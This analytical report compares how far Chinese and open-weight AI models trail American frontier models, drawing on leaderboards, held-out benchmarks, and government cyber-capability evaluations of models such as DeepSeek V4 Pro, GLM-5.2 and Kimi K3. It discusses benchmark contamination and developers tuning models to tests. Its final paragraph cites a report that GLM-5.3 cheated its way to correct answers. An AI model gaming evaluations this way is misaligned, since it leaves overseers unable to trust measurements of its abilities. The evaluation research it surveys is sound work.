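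The same effect appears in an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's published ranking code. In it, Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 1,124 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 is rated 1,074. That 50-point gap is 4.6 per cent, while Stanford's 49-point gap is 3.4 per cent. Stanford HAI also gives its gap as 3.3 per cent in the highlights, apparently because it divided by the higher rating there and by the lower one in the text.

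LiveBench, the test behind Bloomberg's figure, does have a zero, because models earn points for correct answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. But SemiAnalysis' point about ageing tests applies to LiveBench, because the leaders are running out of room to improve. Epoch uses an S-shaped curve to relate capability to benchmark scores. On that curve, the same difference in capability would produce a gap of about 4 points between two models scoring near 50 per cent, but less than 1 point between two scoring near 95 per cent.

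The gap in scores can therefore shrink while the lag in time stays constant. Suppose a follower is always six months behind. While the best score on a test rises by 18 points a year, the gap is 9 points. Once the leaders answer most of the questions correctly and the best score rises by only 6 points a year, the gap is 3 points, though the follower is still six months behind. Bloomberg's figures, 15 then 9 then 3, are consistent with a constant lag. They may also reflect a real catch-up, since DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, took sixth place worldwide.

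Other tests from the same autumn show very different gaps. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports the November results of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark that covers agentic coding, mathematical reasoning, long documents, following instructions and avoiding made-up facts. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 58.95, against 73.62 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By Stanford's method, the gap is 25 per cent, whereas nearly the same model was 3 per cent behind on LiveBench. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on SuperCLUE, was 20 per cent behind.

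Arena's data can be used to compare the percentage gap with the lag in time. In March, the earliest American model rated above Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was Gemini 3 Pro or a rival from the same week in mid-November 2025. Stanford HAI ranks GPT-5.1, from 12 November, just below the Chinese model. From September on, the best Chinese model was Kimi K3, which still ranked below Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was already at the top of Arena on 11 February, according to Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026), which copies the site's table. Counting from that date gives a minimum for the running lag. The ratings come from IT之家's summaries of Arena's tables: the weekly *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for September, *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) for October, and a later summary for November.

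| Date (2026) | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Gap in per cent | Running lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7 | about 4 months |
| 6 September | 1,507 | 1,489 | 18 | 1.2 | at least 207 days |
| 18 October | 1,525 | 1,488 | 37 | 2.5 | at least 249 days |
| 29 November | 1,527 | 1,488 | 39 | 2.6 | at least 291 days |

The gap was 39 points in both March and November, but the lag more than doubled, from about four months to over nine. Between March and September the gap halved while the lag grew, because the top Arena rating barely moved, from 1,505 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 1,507 for Claude Fable 5 in September. On the ECI, by contrast, the frontier rose by more than six points between early February and the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. Gemini 4 Argon took the lead on Arena in October, and the gap doubled within six weeks,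 although Kimi K3's rating changed by only one point.

### What the votes do measure

Arena measures which answer people prefer when they bring their own questions. When Chiang and colleagues presented the site at a conference, they called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Many questions are everyday ones. LMSYS sorted 50,000 early prompts by topic and found role-playing, story writing and programming advice among them. If someone asks for a polite email to a landlord, the best models of February and of November will both write a good one, and voters choose between them by taste. That explains why Arena's top models score so close together. The small gap is also useful to know about, because a person with such a request loses little by using the model in 22nd place.

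People who care about which models the world ends up using have a good argument that the gap on these leaderboards matters more than the gap at the frontier, because few customers need the hardest tasks done and most pay for what they use. In the week to 22 November, IT之家 listed Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 at 1,482 and Claude Fable 5 at 1,504, so voters should prefer Claude about 53 times in 100. Claude Fable 5 cost 50 dollars per million tokens (word fragments) of output, and GLM-5.3 cost 4.40 dollars. Stanford HAI expects cost, speed and reliability to matter more to users as models become harder to tell apart.

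There is some evidence that customers already choose this way. SemiAnalysis considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that built Anthropic's business. It reports that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's paid interface at the end of March. Governments also value usage for its own sake. Chow lists the spread of American AI abroad as one of three questions that Washington has to settle. A cheap model that most people like nearly as much is a serious competitor in foreign markets, even if it is nine months behind.

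The price argument is weaker than the comparison with Claude suggests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first on Arena in November, cost 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 per million output tokens, the same as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 44 points lower. However, Google doesn't let customers run its Gemini models on their own computers, where no supplier could withdraw them. Adoption is also a separate question from how long a dangerous capability stays exclusive, because a model can please nearly all of Arena's voters and still fail at the long, difficult tasks for which developers restrict access.

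### Style, private testing and the view from the top of the table

Voters can't always tell whether an answer is right, so they may reward one that merely looks good. Stanford HAI says that the order, length and style of answers influence votes, regardless of accuracy. Arena tries to correct for this with "style control", which estimates how much features such as length and formatting add to a model's chances of winning a vote and removes that part from its rating. Stanford's figures use the corrected ratings. But the correction can only remove the effects of features Arena has included, and a confident or flattering tone is harder to measure than the number of headings. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, also criticise such rating systems for making it hard to compare a model's ratings across tasks.

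Companies can also adapt to the site by testing unreleased models on Arena under codenames, often in several variants. Arena publishes a rating only for a variant that the company chooses to release. If a developer tries ten variants and keeps the one with the best votes, some of its lead will be luck. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to improve its ranking, which Meta disputed. It isn't clear which side of the gap gains more from private testing, but closed American developers may well do more of it, in which case Arena makes the gap look too wide. The mix of languages may have the same effect, since in the site's early data 77 per cent of conversations were in English and 5 per cent in Chinese.

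One argument that the gap hasn't closed is that few Chinese models rank near the top of the leaderboards. Bloomberg Intelligence counted only three among the 15 models that LiveBench ranked. IT之家 reported that Kimi K3 entered Arena's overall top ten in July. By the end of November it had dropped to 22nd, and no Chinese model ranked higher. But rank is weak evidence of the lag, because one company can fill several places. Anthropic had six of the top ten models that week, and OpenAI had none. The lag depends on how far the best Chinese model is behind the leaders, and in votes on the overall board it was close.

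Arena's separate board for front-end coding, where models build the visible part of websites, gives stronger evidence of a gap. Kimi K3 took first place there in July but had fallen to 23rd by the end of November, with a rating of 1,658. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 1,822, which means that voters should prefer Claude 72 times in 100. They should prefer it 69 times in 100 to the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 60 times in 100 to Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, which was the best Chinese model, in ninth place. These results show that votes can separate strong models when the task is demanding enough.

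## Held-out tests and government evaluation

A developer can raise its model's score on a public test without making the model more capable. Developers train models on text from the web, which tends to include the questions and answers of published benchmarks. Filtering out exact copies is easy, but reworded or translated copies get through, and a model that has seen an answer may simply recall it. Even without a leak, a developer can tune its model to a benchmark by running the benchmark after each change to the training, keeping the changes that raise the score, and giving the model plenty of practice on similar tasks.

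American developers can do all of this too, so public tests understate the lag only if the followers do more of it. They have some reason to, because a company with few customers abroad depends on published scores to get noticed, while OpenAI and Anthropic also learn from what their paying customers do with the models. A developer also chooses which results to publish. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results with Kimi K3 in July 2026, and scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 30 on which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8. Vision and agentic tests made up 24 of the 35. None covered cyberattacks or very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them.

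A held-out test, whose questions the tester keeps private, removes most of these advantages. Comparing how far open-weight models lag on public and held-out tests therefore gives a rough idea of how much the public tests overstate these models' abilities.

### Nine public tests against eight private ones

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 forum study by the people who run WeirdML, made that comparison using 17 benchmarks and about 110 measured lags. The nine public tests cover mathematics (GSM8K, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME), knowledge (MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam) and coding or computer use (Aider Polyglot and Terminal-Bench). The eight private tests are the two parts of FrontierMath, the puzzle sets ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, WeirdML, SimpleBench, FictionLiveBench and METR's time horizons.

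The study sets thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points. The lag is the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. Few benchmarks have results for every major model, so an untested model might have crossed a threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7 judged each case and rejected those in which a missing model would probably have changed the lag much. The study sometimes overruled it, always to keep a measurement it had rejected.

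Open-weight models trailed by roughly eight to ten months on the private tests and four to six on the public ones, so the public tests understated the lag by almost half. On both sets, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and then grew. The study predates Kimi K3, so it can't show whether the lag kept growing after that release.

These lags are longer than lags at release because the method counts every gap that a new model closes, including old ones. On Epoch's index, for example, Kimi K3 closed gaps of up to 240 days, although its lag at release was 133 days. The difference between the ten months and Raschka's 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore doesn't mean that either figure is wrong. The factor of two is more reliable because the same counting method was used for both sets of tests.

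However, the public and private tests also differ in who produced the scores. For six of the nine public tests, at least some scores come from developers or from people who submitted their own runs. Every open-weight result that counted on Humanity's Last Exam was self-reported. Independent groups ran all eight private tests. Developers tend to report scores under favourable settings, so part of the factor of two may come from self-reporting rather than leaked questions. The effect is much the same for someone reading a public leaderboard, since developers can only report scores on tests they can download.

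Errors in the private set probably have the opposite effect, making the lag look too long. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish the ARC-AGI questions in this set, but it has to send them to developers' servers to test closed models, while it tests open-weight models through other companies. Both arrangements could raise closed models' scores.

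The authors still suspect that the lag is longer on real work than on private tests. Developers train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Benchmarks consist of such tasks, so even a private benchmark resembles the training more than an ordinary job does. The authors call this speculation, and their data do not test it.

### WeirdML, FrontierMath and METR's time horizons

WeirdML's results are among the easiest to compare in the private set, because one team ran every model in the same way. In each run, a model has five attempts to write code that solves an unusual machine-learning problem. Its score is the best accuracy from each run, averaged over about five runs on each of 19 tasks.

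*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, published in the summer of 2025, gives the team's results back to GPT-4. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI's o1-preview then moved well ahead in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1, released four months later, fell short of it, as did the improved version of May 2025. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 roughly caught up with DeepSeek that summer but went no further, so open-weight models still had not matched o1-preview after 11 months. On Epoch's index, the Qwen3 model released that July lagged by only 100 days. The team called its conclusions tentative because it was extrapolating from very few releases.

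Kimi K3 shows a similar difference on FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of unpublished and very difficult mathematics problems. In Epoch's first results, as scaling01 noted, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old, even though it scores two points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro on Epoch's combined index. Its lag was therefore more than seven months on this test, compared with a little over four months on the index. The comparison is less reliable because OpenAI, which made GPT-5.2 Pro, can see most of the FrontierMath problems.

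Epoch found about the same lag in a very different test, in which models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The test has only 60 photos of three pieces of furniture, so a handful of answers can change a score noticeably, but few developers are likely to have trained for it.

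METR's time horizons would be the most useful held-out measure because they describe capability in hours of skilled work, but METR has measured few Chinese models. According to a commenter on the 2026 forum study, the last was Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, which completed 58-minute tasks half the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. That put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, a lag of more than eight months. PulseAugur's *METR*, an automated news summary, reports that METR had earlier found DeepSeek's mid-2025 models comparable to the frontier models of late 2024.

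In January 2026 METR moved to a new set of tasks, and *louismegatron's shortform* points out that the new results include no Chinese model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says METR may skip some releases because it lacks the capacity to test them all. METR's results therefore include none of the 2026 models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot.

Louismegatron also argues that a Chinese model can match the American frontier on METR's tasks if the user simply runs it twice, and that it would still cost less. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

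1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would therefore succeed 51 per cent of the time with two tries. The formula holds only if the tries are independent. But a model that fails a task because it lacks some skill will probably fail it again, so a second try helps less than the formula implies. The user also has to recognise which attempt worked, which is easy for a program with good tests and hard for a research plan.

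### Do outside hosts hold open-weight models back?

To keep their questions secret, the WeirdML team, METR and Epoch test open-weight models through third-party hosts that promise to keep no data, since a Chinese developer's own service might store the questions. A software fault or poor setting at the host may make a model score below its real ability. Because this happens mostly on private tests, it could account for part of the difference between the lags measured on public and private tests.

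*How far behind are open models?* raises this objection against its own result. It says that comparing several hosts often reveals the problem, but concedes that subtle faults are hard to detect and can't be ruled out. Hosting can clearly matter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that when the Israeli security firm A Security tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in November 2026, it had to fix the model to one host after an earlier host repeatedly fell back on substitutes.

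Anyone can download the weights, so a tester with its own hardware doesn't need an outside host. When CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran the model itself on cloud servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. To check for faults, it ran GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and matched DeepSeek's published score. This answers most of the hosting objection, though GPQA Diamond wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only in long sessions with tools.

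### What CAISI found about DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the month DeepSeek released it, and published its results on 1 May. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains and describes two of them as held out. One is PortBench, which CAISI built, where a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The other is the part of ARC-AGI-2 that the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish. In the cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, models attempt 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

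| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
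| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| **All** | **Combined rating** | **1,260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **749 ± 46** | **800 ± 28** |

CAISI calculates the combined rating with item response theory, as Epoch does for its index, but applies it to single tasks rather than whole benchmarks. CAISI also leaves out the slope in Epoch's formula, so a model's chance of solving a task depends only on its capability and the task's difficulty. The simpler formula predicted well enough. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time,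 GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 about 76 per cent.

CAISI converted the rating into a lag by finding the American model at the same level, GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 260 days before DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026. CAISI gives the lag as about eight months. It also plotted the best American and Chinese models over time, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and fitted a line to each country's frontier.

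CAISI writes that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months, but doesn't write that the gap is widening. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire suggests that it may be widening because American firms now use AI to speed up their own development. The 2026 forum study also found that the gap had grown, up to that spring.

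DeepSeek's own technical paper, which McGuire quotes, says that V4 trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI puts the gap at eight months, two more than the upper end of DeepSeek's range. CAISI also says that DeepSeek's published scores make V4 look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but DeepSeek never claimed a gap that small.

### How much of the eight months depends on the choice of tests?

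Nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench, and CAISI had not published a full description of it when the evaluation came out. If the eight-month estimate rested entirely on secret questions, readers would have to take it on trust, but the table allows a partial check. On the six public tests outside cyber, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 87.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87.2. Those tests alone would put DeepSeek level with an American model from February, which is close to what its own published results implied. On the other three tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, it was 14 to 17 points behind Claude Opus 4.6.

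So the whole difference comes from three tests. Only two of them are secret. CAISI later described the third, a cyber test, as public, and DeepSeek did no better on it than on the secret ones. All three are difficult enough to separate models, and DeepSeek hadn't reported results on any of them.

Comparing DeepSeek with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, helps show whether DeepSeek's good public scores came from leaked questions or easy tests. If leaks were the cause, DeepSeek should do well against GPT-5.4 mini on public tests and badly against it on secret ones. It led by one point on the public SWE-bench Verified and by three points on the secret PortBench. This is weak evidence against leaks, because OpenAI may have tuned its own model to the public tests just as much. Still, it suggests that DeepSeek looked close to the frontier on public tests because those tests are too easy to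 tell strong models apart. All four models scored at least 90 per cent on all three mathematics tests.

CAISI says it committed to the whole suite in advance and didn't select benchmarks by their results, but the estimated lag still depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain. Counting only the nine tests in the table, the single cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 each get a fifth of the weight and PortBench gets a tenth, so the three tests on which DeepSeek trails make up half of the total. Giving more weight to science and mathematics would produce a shorter lag from the same scores. For someone worried about autonomous hacking or long software tasks, CAISI's weights if anything understate DeepSeek's lag.

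Two other details weaken the result a little. CAISI calls ARC-AGI-2 uncontaminated, although it states in its notes that other parties may have seen the questions, and the leading American developers are the most likely to have done so. The cyber score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only a subset of the tasks and used the statistical model to fill in the rest.

The last objection is that CAISI has an interest in the result. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, found the company's models behind on performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited President Trump's AI plan for the report and said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". An agency whose secretary makes such statements could slant its evaluation choices without falsifying anything.

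CAISI doesn't appear to have hidden unwelcome results in its 2026 reports, though. In the DeepSeek V4 evaluation, it compared costs on seven benchmarks and found DeepSeek cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of them. It also published its statistical model, token budgets and settings. Its estimate of the lag is close to those of people with no stake in American prestige, including eight to ten months in the forum study and seven months from a strict count on Epoch's index for early 2026. Political pressure may have influenced how the Commerce Department presented the findings, but there is little sign that it affected the numbers.

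### Later evaluations: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's previous evaluation of a Chinese model had shown the same split between short questions and long tasks. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1 per cent on the SMT mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5, but only 40.0 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent. It also scored below Claude Opus 4, then more than five months old, on both cyber tests in the evaluation and on SWE-bench Verified.

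By July 2026 the lag looked shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, as similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it scored 41.7 per cent, well below the 60 per cent of the older Claude Opus 4.6.

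Some of the fall from eight months to six is probably due to CAISI changing its tests. The July suite has no abstract-reasoning domain, so it leaves out ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek trailed Claude Opus 4.6 the most. On the eight tests that both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the cyber puzzles and within about two points of it on the other seven. Apart from the cyber puzzles, that is a small improvement, yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to an American model released four months after the one it matched to DeepSeek.

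The report also shows how much the test setup can affect scores. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in the compressed form that Z.ai appears to use for its customers, and it used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, scores on those tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower, so a tester who didn't know about it would have underestimated the model.

The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A week after the announcement, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study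 of the model's hacking ability.

The evaluation used two tests, ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and scores how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where the model must carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The average ExploitBench score for the American models in the table comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

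| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws turned into full code execution, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its single success doesn't mean it could break into a well-run company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

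The testers didn't convert these results into months, and a score of 32 against 76 doesn't convert directly, for the same reasons that Arena's percentages don't. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent on ExploitBench. OpenAI had released that model 84 days before Kimi K3 came out, so Kimi K3 was at least 12 weeks behind on this test. The lag was perhaps much longer, because the first closed model to pass 32 per cent may have come out well before GPT-5.5. The two reports' scores aren't perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 got 21.4 per cent in the first and 24 per cent in the second.

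This study was preliminary, and the way the testers had to host Kimi K3 limited them to a few tests, so the model's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. The testers also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which block many hacking requests in the public versions. This is the right way to measure what a developer has built, but it makes the American scores higher than a member of the public could get.

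Secrecy can't explain Kimi K3's low score on ExploitBench, because the benchmark is public. Chinese models also don't always do badly on new questions. The A Security test of November 2026 used newly built web applications with planted flaws that no model could have seen in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent. None of the five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI did better than GLM-5.3. DeepSeek cost 81 cents per confirmed finding, while the closed models cost between about 10 and 32 dollars, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. Each application had only 14 flaws, so 93 per cent is 13 flaws and 86 per cent is 12. The test included no Anthropic model, and the best systems found nearly every flaw, so a stronger model could not have scored much higher.

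## Tests of single skills, above all cyberattack

Developers usually restrict a model because of one skill, and a lag averaged over mathematics, coding and general knowledge can be a poor guide to how long others will take to match that skill. Kimi K3, for example, was 133 days behind on Epoch's general index but scored less than half as high as the best American models on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome.

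One possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain very little about hacking. This is a hypothesis, since outsiders don't know what Moonshot trained on.

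If that barrier exists, a developer can get around it by training for the skill directly. Z.ai let GLM-5.3, its August 2026 model, practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench in July. A month later, Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai's set-up may have been more generous than the government testers', but that alone is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap.

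The lag in a dangerous skill matters more for containment than the average lag across skills, because that skill is the reason for keeping the weights private. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor or ban users, and people can remove the safeguards. AISI therefore treats the lag as preparation time for defenders who can already use the strongest closed models.

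### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

In that study, published in July 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two open-weight models it considered likely to lead in hacking when they came out. It used 70 narrow tasks that each test a specific skill. Of these, 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task. AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, mainly "The Last Ones", the simulated network that Kimi K3 later attempted.

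For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model that did about equally well and counted the months between their releases.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model, narrow tasks | Lag | Closest closed model, "The Last Ones" | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months |

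The headline figure of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro may lag by more than seven months on the range, because it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been at the frontier.

In 2025 AISI found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September. The lag has probably shrunk since then, but the 2025 figure comes from internal evaluations, so outsiders can't check whether the comparison is like for like.

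The narrow tasks could make the open-weight and closed models look closer than they are, since 43 of the 70 are at the two easiest levels. Two of AISI's results are fairly good evidence against this. GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four levels, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks with a larger token budget.

On the range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. CAISI's software tests give some support to the second explanation, since GLM-5.2 was also well behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the long program-rewriting tasks. If that explanation is right, a developer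 that makes its model better at long tasks in general will also shorten its lag in network attacks, even without training the model to hack.

Open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. Low prices let an attacker try many times, which partly makes up for a low success rate.

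AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it thinks its results slightly understate their ability. It also says that the results don't support conclusions about other skills or predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

### Why Epoch's figure is longer

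Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated the lag from Epoch's cyber index, a version of its capabilities index that covers hacking. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matched the score closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's shortest estimate had been four months, for the weaker GLM-5.2.

The frontier moved sharply between AISI's matching points and Epoch's. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could handle was doubling every eight months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that, on Epoch's index, Mythos Preview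 was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

CAISI's results suggest that this movement isn't the main reason for the difference. In September the agency put GLM-5.3's lag at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. It had given the same figure for GLM-5.2 in July, before the frontier jumped and a new generation of open-weight models came out. These are only two assessments, and CAISI may have changed its tests, but they point to a difference in method between CAISI and Epoch.

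The difference could come from where each count starts. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later. Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in early February, six to seven months earlier, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about four months earlier. If GLM-5.3's ability lies somewhere between the February and April models, the lag is six to seven months counted from the last closed models it equalled, and about four months counted from the first public one to beat it. The second count fits the definition of lag used for the general indices.

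Epoch's index also includes difficult tests such as AISI's ranges and ExploitBench, where open-weight models do worst. Its result is close to the seven months AISI found on the range, so the mix of tests may also explain part of the difference.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The lag differs from one hacking skill to another. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit them, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, behind both of those models and well below the 78.0 that Abdullahi's article gives for Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

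CyberGym is a weak test of which model leads, though, because Mythos Preview was already scoring near the test's ceiling in April. The A Security test had the same problem.

Other evidence also suggests that open models can find many software flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the vulnerability analyses that Anthropic had published to show what Mythos could do. The security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, at detecting one common kind of web flaw. But Semgrep's technology chief, Drew Dennison, told SC Media in July that open-weight models had not yet caught up with Mythos's most consequential capabilities. So a developer that withholds a model to keep others from finding ordinary flaws is probably withholding a capability that open models already have. The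 ability to build attacks and carry them through a network has stayed exclusive to leading closed models for longer.

The security research firm Irregular tested that last ability with 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship, completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That implies a lag of about eight months, though Irregular did not present it as a measurement.

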